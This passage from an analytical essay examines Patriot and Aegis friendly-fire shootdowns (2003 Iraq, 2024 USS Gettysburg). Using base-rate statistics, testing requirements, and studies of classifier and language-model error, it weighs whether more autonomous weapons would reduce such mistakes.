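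The operators could have called up more data about the track, including its speed, to help them tell a missile from an aircraft. Riggs reports that the interceptors launched before anyone could check. The pilot, Nathan White, saw them coming and tried to evade them, but they reached him in less than 10 seconds, Navy officials told his father. The screens on the ground showed that a missile had been destroyed, and the crews celebrated until they learned they had hit White's aircraft.

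An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### The second jet and the following day

The other F/A-18 was nearly shot down too. According to Riggs's sources, its symbol changed from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles farther south. Alpha had orders to launch, but because it was farther from the apparent threat, its officers had more time. They examined the flight data first and did not fire.

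The next day, Echo's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command center. The battery had authority to fire in that situation, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft, according to the same sources.

These accounts are anonymous, and no official summary confirms them. If they are accurate, operators could catch the software's errors when they had time to look at the data or a recent reason to doubt the screen.

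### Misclassified jet or false track

In most accounts, Patriot tracked the F/A-18 itself but misclassified it. Lewis writes that the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board likewise says that in both shootdowns Patriot classified an aircraft as a missile. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) gives the same account, as did Hawley in 2007.

In 2017, Hawley gave a different explanation, writing that the F/A-18 was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". In his account, electromagnetic interference between radars had created a track for a missile that did not exist, and Patriot fired at it. Near the predicted meeting point, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, which searched for the missile and found the jet instead.

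The number of sources on each side is a poor guide to which side is right. Lewis briefed the Defense Science Board's panel several times, so his agreement with the panel is not fully independent. Hawley had read the Army's secret reports and spoken to one of its lead technical investigators, but he had already read the reports by 2007, when he still called the jet misclassified.

Riggs's details offer some support for misclassification. The command center's screen reportedly showed one ballistic missile and one unknown target, as it would have if Patriot had mislabeled one of the two jets. If the missile had been a third, imaginary object, the screen should also have shown two unknown targets, unless the radar had merged the jets into one track. The other jet's label changed from unknown to missile, which also suggests that the system was mislabeling real aircraft that night.

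Hawley's version also depends on a coincidence. An interceptor's seeker searches only a limited part of the sky, so the false track must have led the interceptor very close to the F/A-18. This would be less surprising if the radar had built the false track partly from the jet's own echoes. The two versions would then overlap, because the track would have come partly from a real aircraft but shown the wrong speed and path.

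It may be impossible to settle the question because there were no working recorders. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. Misclassification seems somewhat more likely, but Hawley's version deserves to be taken seriously because he knew the system well.

### What each version means for a better classifier

If Patriot tracked the jet and mislabeled it, a better classifier could probably have saved White. Riggs says an Iraqi missile flew at up to three times the speed of sound, far faster than a jet returning from a bombing run. A ballistic missile also follows an arc and cannot turn back toward an aircraft carrier. The unused display of track data suggests that the computer had the correct speed. If so, the classifier needed only to give it enough weight.

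If interference created the track, the classifier may have worked correctly. A false track could have the speed and path of a ballistic missile, and even a perfect classifier would then classify it as one. The remedy would have to come earlier, in the processing that decides which echoes belong to a real object, or later, in the interceptor. A seeker that compared the object it found with its intended target might have detected that the object was flying like an airplane, but it would have had very little time to do so.

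Agreement between batteries is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Patriot radar shows a passing jet as a missile once in 1,000 passes. If two batteries make such errors independently, both will be wrong once in a million passes, and a matching report is strong evidence of a real missile. But if half of one battery's errors also occur in the other, both will be wrong once in 2,000 passes. Batteries that run the same software and face the same interference are much closer to the second case. The operators near Karbala treated the second report as confirmation, and a machine that combined reports would have made the same mistake unless its designers had allowed for common causes of error.

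### The friendly report from the E-3

The E-3's report was the best evidence that the jets were friendly. To use it, Patriot had to determine that its own track and the E-3's were of the same aircraft. A computer can do this by comparing positions, speeds and headings, but small errors in either radar's position measurements can make one aircraft look like two.

The Defense Science Board found that American air defenses lacked the communication links and the means to routinely share and match their tracks, though people tended to assume they did so. These capabilities were "simply not there". A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", in contact only with its battalion headquarters. One of Lewis's briefings to the panel concerned limits in Pentagon regulations on matching tracks, so rules may have been an obstacle as well as equipment.

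If Patriot had mislabeled the F/A-18 as an Iraqi ballistic missile, a successful match would have exposed the error. If it had instead displayed a false track, the friendly report would have matched only the jet, and the nonexistent missile would have stayed on the screen beside it. The director would then have known that a friendly aircraft was close to the intercept point, but he might still have fired if he believed that a chemical warhead was seconds away.

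Lewis adds that some of the friendly identification was available to the operator, who had not been following it before the misclassification. Better equipment could have combined the two reports automatically, though a more attentive operator might also have done so.

### Mode 4

The Defense Science Board's first criticism was that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" throughout the war. It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough for a lasting fix. The panel noted that even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown because so many coalition flights were passing so many batteries.

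Mode 4 did not necessarily fail in the same way each time. The battery that shot down the Tornado had a working Mode 4 interrogator, and the fault was apparently in the aircraft. The Board's published summary does not give a failure rate or identify which part of the system usually failed. The Board recommended fixing Mode 4 and setting up safe return corridors, which would protect an aircraft even if its transponder was not working.

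A better classifier would still have lacked the same replies. It could have stopped counting a missing reply as evidence of a hostile missile, which would have helped the Tornado, but it could not have used a missing reply to confirm that an aircraft was friendly.

### Two engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly jets during the invasion, so the Army's research laboratory reported a fratricide rate of 18 percent, which Hawley calls unacceptable. CBS News counted 12 engagements, three of them with American or allied planes, presumably including the F-16.

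The figure is the share of Patriot's engagements that hit friendly aircraft. The chance that Patriot would shoot at a friendly aircraft flying past was far smaller. The figure also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had intercepted 40 more missiles, the rate would have fallen from 2 in 11 to 2 in 51, or about 4 percent, even though the same three airmen would have died.

Eleven engagements are too few to estimate the fratricide rate precisely. Even if they were independent trials, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 percent. The observed rate is good evidence of a serious problem, but a poor baseline for measuring whether a new machine or crew does better.

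### More autonomy in each case

The three meanings of "more autonomy" lead to different results, and for the F/A-18 they also depend on which explanation is right.

| Case | Same software firing alone | Better software advising a human | Better software firing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Fires, perhaps sooner | Probably prevents the launch, if it has narrower criteria or a wider picture | Probably holds fire, on the same condition |
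| F/A-18, mislabeled jet | Fires, probably sooner | Probably prevents the launch, if the correct label arrives in time | Probably holds fire |
| F/A-18, false track | Fires, probably sooner | Helps only if it recognizes the false track or warns of the nearby jet | Holds fire only if it does the same |

Accounts differ on whether the battery that shot down the Tornado was in automatic mode, but this hardly matters. The label on the screen determined the outcome, and removing the crew would not have changed it.

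The same software might have spared the Tornado, though, if it had been programmed to wait until the last useful moment to fire. CBS News reports that Patriot's computers usually corrected their false missile tracks on their own, and the British board expected the Tornado's label to change. This is the best support in either case for Arkin's argument that a machine can hold its fire. But someone would have had to decide how much risk the soldiers at the radar should bear. A crew could also have followed the same rule if the Army had taught it to them.

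Patriot's existing software was already firing almost on its own when it shot down the F/A-18. A person made the launchers ready, and the computer chose when to fire. If the launchers had been ready all along, Patriot would probably have fired as soon as the track met its criteria for a target. It might also have fired at the second F/A-18 and at some of the 15 tracks on Echo's screen the next day. By Riggs's account, people stopped more mistaken launches that week than they let through.

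Putting the batteries in semi-automatic mode would have been safer, because an order to get ready would not have started a launch. It might not have saved White, because the operators were confident that they were under attack and could well have approved the shot. But they would have had a few more seconds, which might have been enough to check the target's speed.

Better software could have corrected the label or warned the director that in automatic mode his order would fire the missiles. The warning would have required no improvement in classification, and it would have been useful whether the apparent missile was a mislabeled jet or a false track. It would at least have made him decide whether to shoot.

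Better software that fired on its own would have been faster. It could have checked the track's velocity and searched for a matching E-3 report in the time it took the director to speak. But the same software would also have stopped displaying the track to the operators as a missile, so they would have had no reason to prepare the launchers.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that these shootdowns are evidence only against crude, rule-bound software, not against a system that would weigh speed, location, Iraqi air activity and reports from other radars.

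This is mostly right, and the Tornado case supports it. Ordinary information would have cleared the jet, including the location of a friendly air base, the published return procedure and the absence of Iraqi aircraft. But the battery that fired lacked its communications equipment, so a more advanced machine in the same position would have needed much of this information stored in advance. Somebody would have had to enter it and keep it current, and this battery had not even received its Mode 1 codes.

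Defenders can also point to human errors in both cases. Planners had routed returning aircraft without regard to the Patriots. The Army sent a battery to war before its communications equipment had arrived, and did not pass on what the crew in Jordan had learned about false tracks. The director near Karbala gave an order whose effect he did not understand or remember, and neither he nor anyone else aborted the interceptors.

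Most of these errors happened well before the launches, and would also have affected a machine that replaced the operators. The British summary does not mention fear or fatigue among the causes of the Tornado's loss. The F/A-18 shootdown near Karbala is closer to the kind of error Arkin describes, because the operators expected a chemical attack and grew more certain with each report. But the Vincennes crew trusted their expectations over correct data from the computer, while near Karbala the computer reported a missile that did not exist and the operators' expectations gave them little reason to question it.

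## How accurate a classifier would have to be

A defender of autonomous weapons has to show that a machine would not add errors as serious as the ones it removes. Better software might have recognized the Tornado and the F/A-18, but it would also have had to classify every other coalition aircraft that came within range of a Patriot radar during the invasion, and one new mistake could have killed another crew. Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so even a very accurate classifier could have made several such mistakes.

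### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties (each a single flight by one aircraft) and nine enemy ballistic missiles over 30 days. A classifier that recognized 99 percent of missiles and mistook 1 friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would correctly label about 8.9 of the nine missiles (0.99 × 9). It would also label about 4.1 friendly aircraft as missiles (41,000 ÷ 10,000). If Patriot fired at all 13 targets labeled as missiles, about 32 percent of them would be friendly.

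Bayes' rule puts this in general terms. It gives the probability that a target really is a missile once the classifier has raised an alarm:

P(missile | alarm) = P(alarm | missile) × P(missile) ÷ [P(alarm | missile) × P(missile) + P(alarm | friend) × P(friend)]

The vertical bar means "given". Missiles made up 9 of 41,009 objects, so P(missile) is about 0.00022, and multiplying it by the detection rate of 0.99 gives 0.000217. For friendly aircraft, multiplying their share of 0.99978 by the false-alarm rate of 0.0001 gives about 0.0001. The rule then gives 0.000217 ÷ 0.000317, or about 68 percent. A classifier that catches 99 percent of missiles can therefore be wrong in about 32 percent of its alarms.

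The Office of Technology Assessment anticipated this problem in its 1993 report *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*. It noted that in exercises on test ranges, a few percent of the targets that crews identified as hostile were friendly. That error rate might have been acceptable in a struggle for survival against the Warsaw Pact. In a smaller war, with mostly friendly aircraft in the sky, the same kind of error could bring down as many friendly aircraft as the enemy did.

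The Patriot that shot down the Tornado had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and an alarm of that kind was even less likely to be correct. If Iraq had no aircraft in the air to launch one, every such alarm was false, however accurate the classifier.

The table below repeats the calculation for other error rates, assuming that the classifier catches 99 percent of ballistic missiles in every row and that Patriot fires at everything the classifier labels a missile.

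| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | Expected number of friendly targets | Friendly share of all targets | Chance of no such mistake in 41,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 32% | 2% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% | 66% |
| 1 in 800,000 | 0.05 | 0.6% | 95% |

The third row matches the actual record of two shootdowns in 41,000 flights, which was the result of the software and the crews together. The software alone mislabeled aircraft more often, if Riggs's sources are right that crews held fire on several other false missiles. The last column shows that a system as dangerous as Patriot was in 2003 would have had about a one-in-seven chance of getting through the invasion without shooting down a friendly aircraft, so one war without such a shootdown is weak evidence that a system is safe.

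### Testing for such a rare error

If p is the chance of a mistake on one flight, the chance of no mistakes in n flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of no mistakes in 41,000 flights, p has to be about 1 in 800,000, which is roughly 40 times better than the 2003 record.

To be 95 percent confident that a classifier's error rate is below 1 in 800,000, testers would have to see it handle about 2.4 million flights without a mistake, far more flights than there were in the war. A classifier with exactly that error rate would have a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in n flights when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the error rate, and solving for n gives the 2.4 million. One mistake during the test would raise the requirement to about 3.8 million.

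The coalition flew almost 1,400 sorties a day, and at that pace the test would take nearly five years. Engineers could go faster by disconnecting the classifier from any launcher and running it on civil air traffic, but that traffic would include few aircraft diving toward a military base with a dead transponder. A simulator can produce millions of such dives, though only with the faults that engineers thought to include. They could easily have left out a power failure that triggers no cockpit warning, or interference between neighboring radars. If engineers retrain the classifier after the test, the results no longer fully apply to it.

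Cummings's certification test in Technology and Society is easier to meet, because it requires only that a weapon be significantly better than people. About 61,000 flawless flights, a realistic number to test, would show with 95 percent confidence that a machine's error rate was below 1 in 20,500. But two shootdowns are too few to estimate precisely the rate the machine has to beat. They are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 5,700 and 1 in 170,000, and showing that a machine beat the lower rate would take roughly 500,000 flawless flights.

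All these figures treat a flight as a single chance to make a mistake, but several batteries may track the same aircraft, and each may classify it many times. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million independent observations, a 95 percent chance of no mistakes would require an error rate of about 1 in 39 million per observation. Demonstrating that rate in a test with no errors would take about 117 million observations.

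That probably overstates the difficulty, because repeated observations of one aircraft are far from independent. A jet that looks ordinary on one radar sweep will usually look ordinary on the next. But many of the 41,000 flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher than 1 in 20,500. So 1 in 800,000 is only a rough guide to the reliability required.

### Independent checks and shared faults

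No single check has to be that reliable if several independent ones must all fail before Patriot fires at a friendly aircraft. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, a transponder check wrongly marks 10 percent of friendly aircraft as hostile, and so does a check that needs no reply, such as one based on radar echoes from the engines. If the two are independent and a crew fires only when both indicate an enemy, 1 percent of friendly aircraft are at risk (0.1 × 0.1).

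Two independent checks that each fail on 1 friendly flight in 1,000 would be good enough for the 2003 war, since both would fail on only 1 flight in a million. A shared fault, like the interference that two batteries may both have faced near Karbala, removes most of that gain. If a single fault defeats both checks on 1 flight in 10,000, and each check still fails on 1 in 1,000 overall, both will fail on about 1 flight in 9,900. A third or fourth check with the same weakness would hardly help, because all of them would still fail together on at least 1 flight in 10,000.

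A dead transponder is a fault of this kind because it silences every IFF mode at once, so three unanswered modes are only one piece of evidence. Patriot's software also used the lack of a reply when it classified a track, so the same fault could affect both the classification and the crew's later IFF check. A report from a radar plane would be an independent check only if the plane's crew had identified the jet in some other way, such as by following it from takeoff. The Office of Technology Assessment admitted in a footnote that its own two checks might not be independent in combat, because battle damage can change how an aircraft looks on radar and break its transponder.

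Designers should therefore choose checks that fail for different reasons. An engine's radar echo doesn't depend on the transponder's power supply, and a plan of the day's return routes doesn't depend on either. A more powerful classifier that uses the same radar data may add much less protection than its accuracy alone suggests.

### From written criteria to learned ones

People wrote the criteria Patriot used in 2003, so the Royal Air Force board could examine them and conclude that they were too broad. Most current research uses neural networks. During training, software adjusts a network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. Nobody writes down what a missile looks like, and the finished network contains no list of criteria that an investigator could read.

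A learned classifier can combine many weak clues. It might learn that a certain mix of speed, height and descent is typical of jets returning to base, even though each value alone could fit a missile. It can also give a score for how closely a track resembles its training examples, instead of a yes or no.

Written rules, however, are easier to check by reasoning. If a rule requires a target to be moving faster than any coalition jet can fly, engineers don't need millions of flights to show that a correctly tracked jet will never satisfy it. They can rarely make such an argument about a neural network. But the rule would not stop Patriot from firing at a false track that appeared to be moving at a missile's speed.

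A network may also learn something other than what its designers intended. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on two image sets from synthetic aperture radar, which produces detailed pictures of the ground. The older set, MSTAR, shows ten types of military vehicle under idealized conditions. Because networks were already scoring near 99 percent on it, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced the newer set, which shows 40 civilian types in several kinds of terrain.

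Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on the vehicle with its surroundings blanked out.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle alone | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar terrain | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new terrain | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, a network given only a thin frame of background, and never a vehicle, still identified the right vehicle almost three times in four. In each collection, the terrain around a vehicle indicated its type. That clue hurt accuracy in new terrain, where the network did better with no background. A larger model that other researchers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images scored only 16.8 percent on whole images in new terrain.

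An aircraft track has no grass or trees around it, so these percentages don't carry over to Patriot, but a similar problem could arise. For example, if most of the missile tracks in a training set came from one test range, a network might learn to recognize the range's radar settings instead of the missiles. It would then pass tests at that range but fail in Kuwait.

### Jamming and unfamiliar aircraft

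*JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant evidence. It describes a network that works with the very short radar pulses that were still in development in 1993. The network first tries to separate the aircraft's echo from jamming, then identifies both. It recognized 12 simulated aircraft types about 94 percent of the time, against 86 percent for the best earlier method tested. With real radar measurements of three types, it scored about 96 percent.

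Heavy jamming lowered these scores, to about 76 percent in the hardest test, where the noise and the jamming were each ten times as strong as the aircraft's echo. That is still high for a choice among 12 types, and it suggests that a modern system could extract useful information from signals that a 2003 operator could not have interpreted.

These scores can't be compared directly with 1 in 800,000, because confusing one fighter with another may be harmless, and telling a jet from a ballistic missile is usually much easier than telling two jets apart. The tests are also far too small to demonstrate such a low error rate. Shaya's largest test set had 77,791 images. Even a perfect score would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 26,000, and many of the images are near-duplicates, so the real bound would be weaker.

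Researchers elsewhere in the field often work with much higher false-alarm rates. *EchoHawk* (2026), which describes an acoustic drone detector, reports detection rates at false-alarm rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, the flights over Iraq would have produced 410 false alarms.

Classifiers have more trouble with an object missing from their training data than with a noisy signal. Shaya trained networks on images of 40 vehicle types taken from two angles above the horizon, but left out ten of the types at one angle. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the networks recognized only 9 percent of the missing vehicles at the angle where they had no examples. They misidentified almost 90 percent of those images as vehicles they had seen at that angle. Accuracy was 22 percent when no type had examples at that angle, so adding examples of the other 30 types made the networks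 less accurate on the ten that were left out.

Shaya calls these answers confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted which vehicle the network named and did not measure its confidence. The network also had no way to answer "unknown". As a safeguard, Shaya suggests sending an image to a human analyst when the library has no example of a candidate vehicle from a similar angle. This needs only information the radar already has.

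Zhao and colleagues gave their network a way to reject unfamiliar aircraft. They trained it on nine types and tested it on those plus three others. It accepted 99.75 percent of the familiar aircraft, but a system can achieve that by rejecting almost nothing. A better test is to compare a random unfamiliar aircraft with a random familiar one. The network rated the unfamiliar one as less familiar about 90.5 percent of the time. That is much better than guessing, but the network would still mistake many unfamiliar aircraft for familiar ones.

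*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar-image recognition, lists new target types, unfamiliar conditions and jamming among the things a good system should handle. The 2026 results show progress on jamming, but new surroundings still cause severe failures.

### Whether the machine's confidence means anything

A machine can hold fire on uncertain identifications only if its confidence scores are accurate. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the tracks it rates 90 percent likely to be missiles are missiles. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares calibration methods on MSTAR radar images. It identifies differences between training and test conditions as a significant obstacle, especially when training data are scarce. The images are of ground vehicles,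 so the study shows only that the problem exists in radar recognition.

The probability that a track is a missile also depends on how common missiles are. Suppose engineers calibrate a classifier on a test set in which half the tracks are missiles, and it rates a track 99 percent likely to be one. The evidence is then 99 times as probable for a missile as for an aircraft. In Iraq, where there were 9 missiles to 41,000 friendly flights, the same evidence would give odds of 99 × 9 to 41,000, or about a 2 percent chance of a missile. The classifier would need a rough estimate of how common missiles were, which commanders often don't have at the start of a war.

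### Premature closure in machines

Arkin described scenario fulfillment as "a form of premature cognitive closure," which means settling on an answer too early, and wrote that robots "need not be vulnerable" to it. Some machines certainly avoid one version of this error. A program that multiplies likelihood ratios gets the same result in whatever order the evidence arrives, so it doesn't give evidence extra weight for arriving first.

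Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are different. The best evidence comes from medicine, where premature closure is a familiar cause of misdiagnosis. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from several hundred multiple-choice medical questions and told five models that they could decline to answer. The models still chose a wrong option for 53 to 82 percent of these questions.

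Instructions to be cautious reduced the average from about 70 percent to 48 percent. For four of the five models, accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about one percentage point, so the change was worth making, but much of the problem remained.

When conversations lacked important details, the models answered too soon in 73 to 96 percent of the cases with no obvious danger, but in only 5 to 36 percent of the urgent ones. The same sensitivity to danger would not necessarily make a weapon safer. The cautious response to an alarming medical sign is usually to send the patient to a doctor, but in air defense an alarming sign may be a reason to fire.

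Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, tested anchoring, the tendency to stay with a first idea. A language model questioned simulated patients who each had two illnesses. The researchers ran each case twice, opening with the symptoms of a different illness each time. GPT-5.6 found the illness suggested by the opening symptoms about twice as often as the other. When the researchers made it ask more questions than it otherwise would have, it mostly added wrong diagnoses.

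This only partly matches the Vincennes, because the model's first idea was correct but incomplete, while the crew's was wrong. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports closer parallels. In one, a model diagnosed an infection and kept that diagnosis through three rounds of the case, even after molecular data became available. It never found the patient's relapsed bone marrow disease. In another, the model kept its original diagnosis without using new pathology results that would have pointed to a different cancer. These are individual cases, so they show that the error happens but not how often.

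Kesmen and colleagues also found evidence that supports Arkin's view. On one of their two sets of cases, a simple statistical model could recover the complete list of illnesses for 79 to 99 percent of the full patient records. GPT-5.6 did so for 11 percent of the same kind of record, and the best of the six language models for 26 percent. The simple model did one narrow task, while the language models had to work from general knowledge. Still, the comparison suggests that anchoring comes from a particular kind of machine and can be avoided.

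Radar tracks can be classified without a language model, and newer language models may do better than the ones in these studies. But narrower systems, which have neither language nor fear, can also produce something similar to scenario fulfillment, as Shaya's networks did when they labeled unfamiliar vehicles as familiar ones. Even a program that applies Bayes' rule perfectly will keep a bad assumption despite contrary evidence if its designers make the starting odds extreme enough. Arkin's claim is true of some possible machines, but a buyer would have to test whether it is true of a particular weapon.

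### The cost of holding fire

Holding fire when unsure, as Arkin suggests, would probably have spared all three aircraft, but it would also let some real attackers through. A simple model shows how serious that drawback can be.

Suppose a classifier gives every track a score, and the scores for missiles and for friendly aircraft form two bell curves of equal width. Patriot fires at any track that scores above a threshold. With the original threshold, the classifier catches 99 percent of missiles and mistakes 1 in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile. Raising the threshold until the classifier mistakes only 1 in 800,000 friendly flights for a missile lowers the share of missiles it catches to about 91 percent. The chance that it misses at least one of nine missiles then rises from 9 percent to 57 percent.

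In 2003, commanders feared that any of those missiles might carry a chemical warhead. Few would have accepted a better-than-even chance of letting one through to avoid about four mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, though the aircrews might have. Only a better classifier or better data could reduce both risks, by moving the two curves further apart. Real scores also might not follow bell curves. If interference creates a track that looks exactly like a missile, any threshold that excludes it will also exclude real missiles.

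The right threshold for firing depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If the aim is to minimize expected deaths, a machine should fire when the chance that the target is an attacker exceeds F ÷ (F + M), where F is the number of people who would die if it fired at a friendly or civilian aircraft and M is the number who would die if it let an attacker through. A Tornado carries two people, and the Scud that hit Dhahran in 1991 killed 28. With those figures, the machine should fire at anything with more than about a 7 percent chance of being a missile. If the average missile that got through killed only two people, the threshold would be 50 percent.

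The balance was very different for the Vincennes because Flight 655 carried about 290 people. If an attack by a real F-14 would have killed 30 sailors, an invented figure, the threshold would be about 91 percent. In the worked example for that shootdown, the false Mode II reading raised the chance of a fighter to 83 percent. A machine with a 91 percent threshold would have held fire despite the false reading if it had the correct altitude. With the altitude wrong as well, the chance rose to 99.8 percent and the machine would have fired.

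Few navies would value a civilian airliner and their own ship this way, and a machine would apply whatever values its owners chose. Zhao and colleagues measured how well their network could reject unfamiliar aircraft, but not how many attackers would get through if it held fire on the doubtful ones. Buyers would need both figures to set a sensible threshold.

Waiting until the last useful moment to fire has a much smaller downside than not firing at all, because more radar returns can separate the two curves. Waiting would help most with an aircraft whose path was about to change, as the Tornado's was, and least with a persistent false track, because ten more seconds of the same faulty evidence would leave the classification just as wrong.

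## Whether identification data have become reliable since 2003

Even a well-tuned classifier can use only the data it receives. Arkin expected machines to combine more information from more sources than a person could. In 2003 some of those sources were missing, because Mode 4 often failed and the battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link to its headquarters. The US military has since replaced Mode 4 and extended the networks over which ships, aircraft and batteries share tracks. But in December 2024 an American cruiser with both improvements shot down a US Navy jet, and in March 2026 Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three US Air Force jets.

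### Repairs since 2003

Mode 5 is harder to copy or jam than Mode 4. An aircraft can also use it to report its position, which makes it easier to match the reply to the right track. The Pentagon planned to finish switching to Mode 5 by 2020, and by 2024 both the cruiser and the jet it shot down had the new mode. The Navy is still modernizing its interrogators, the equipment that sends the signals that prompt these replies. One $15 million order is for a shipboard interrogator that the Navy can update through software, according to Intelligence Community News' *BAE Systems secures US Navy Friend or Foe system contract*.

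Mode 5 still needs a working transponder, so it would not have identified the Tornado if a power failure had disabled the jet's transponder. It would not have helped Flight 655 either, because airliners do not carry it. Most airliners now broadcast their position and identity, but without encryption, so an enemy could imitate the broadcast.

An American carrier group relies mainly on two networks for shared tracks. Ships and aircraft use Link 16 to exchange tracks they have already worked out, and each aircraft also sends its own position and identity in a message called a PPLI (precise participant location and identification). The receiving computer still has to match that message to its own radar track, as Patriot would have had to do with the E-3's report near Karbala. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares the radar measurements themselves, so several ships and planes can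 build a single track of one object.

The Army's counterpart for Patriot is the Integrated Battle Command System, which combines data from different radars so that a battery no longer depends on its own radar. The Army approved full production in 2023 and planned to convert its Patriot battalions over several years. It changed firing authority sooner, and Hawley reported that by 2017 it had added checks on the decision to fire. These checks give a crew time to look for more evidence but do not supply any. The Army does not publish its classification criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how far it has narrowed the ones that the Tornado met.

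### The USS Gettysburg shootdown

The Gettysburg is a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes. It carried the latest version of Aegis, according to American Homefront Project (2025), and it directed air defense for the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group was fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea.

The cruiser and the carrier had practiced little together. The Navy had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days because it was short of refueling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. It entered the Red Sea on 18 December 2024 and had no part in planning the strikes the carrier launched three days later. Many people in its combat information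 center did not know when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

The Houthis responded to the strikes with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles earlier than the Navy expected. The carrier strike group then reassigned some of its strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times.

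While the last jets were returning, a new watch took over in the combat information center. The ship's helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the SPY-1 radar's coverage. The E-2D Hawkeye, a radar plane that watches the airspace for the group, had a radar problem, and the ship's IFF was malfunctioning.

Two F/A-18F Super Hornets appeared on the cruiser's screens as unknown contacts, and the ship's crew mistook them for cruise missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. GMT on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea), the ship fired a missile at each. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit. The second jet's pilot switched on the afterburners, and the other missile passed a plane length or two behind the jet. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. All four aviators in the two jets survived.

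At 11:25 a military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the group had identified as a missile. Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Almost five minutes passed before the officer in charge of the group's watch ordered anyone to hold or cease fire.

### What the ship's systems showed

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, on IFF trouble that several crew members said was frequent. Old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies sometimes did not appear, and the system sometimes failed to match replies to the tracks from CEC. Some IFF tracks also spiraled.

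Link 16 had been getting worse for weeks. That evening it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. GMT, coming back more than two hours before the cruiser fired. It may still not have been working properly, because the investigation listed a PPLI problem among the ship's deficiencies.

The Navy had known about some of this for months. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment, which began in September, the Navy found "significant degradation" in the system connecting the Gettysburg to the rest of the group. The problems affected identification and mutual tracking, among other functions.

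The IFF fault was not confined to one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that it was "across the board" and that the service and its contractors were correcting the software. The Navy has spent more than $55 million on Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. In its fiscal 2025 report, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, also noted continuing concerns about software stability and hardware reliability in the displays and SPY-1 radar of one recent version of Aegis.

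The Navy's press release, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), doesn't mention the equipment. It blames a lack of joint training, cohesion in the group, and "forceful backup" (speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake) on the cruiser. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, though its own article lists the IFF and radar malfunctions among the causes. The investigation's wording is a better guide, and it includes the state of the IFF and Link 16 among the grounds for judging the captain's decision.

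### Equipment errors and human errors

The missing Mode 5 replies, the failures to match replies to tracks and the Link 16 outages were equipment faults. The decisions to shorten the training, leave the cruiser out of the planning and issue an incomplete air-defense plan were human errors made well before the launches. On the night, the crew did not follow its procedures, the captain fired, and nobody with the authority to stop the second shot did so, though the investigation found that the admiral commanding the group should have.

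The IFF failure belongs to both groups. The system was faulty, but the crew had also not properly reported the problem up the chain of command, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch did not know about it. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

Investigators thought people could still have prevented the shootdown. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required". This is good evidence for Arkin's view that people under pressure can neglect data they already have. But the finding covers the whole group, including people on the carrier, so the Gettysburg's screens may not have shown all the information.

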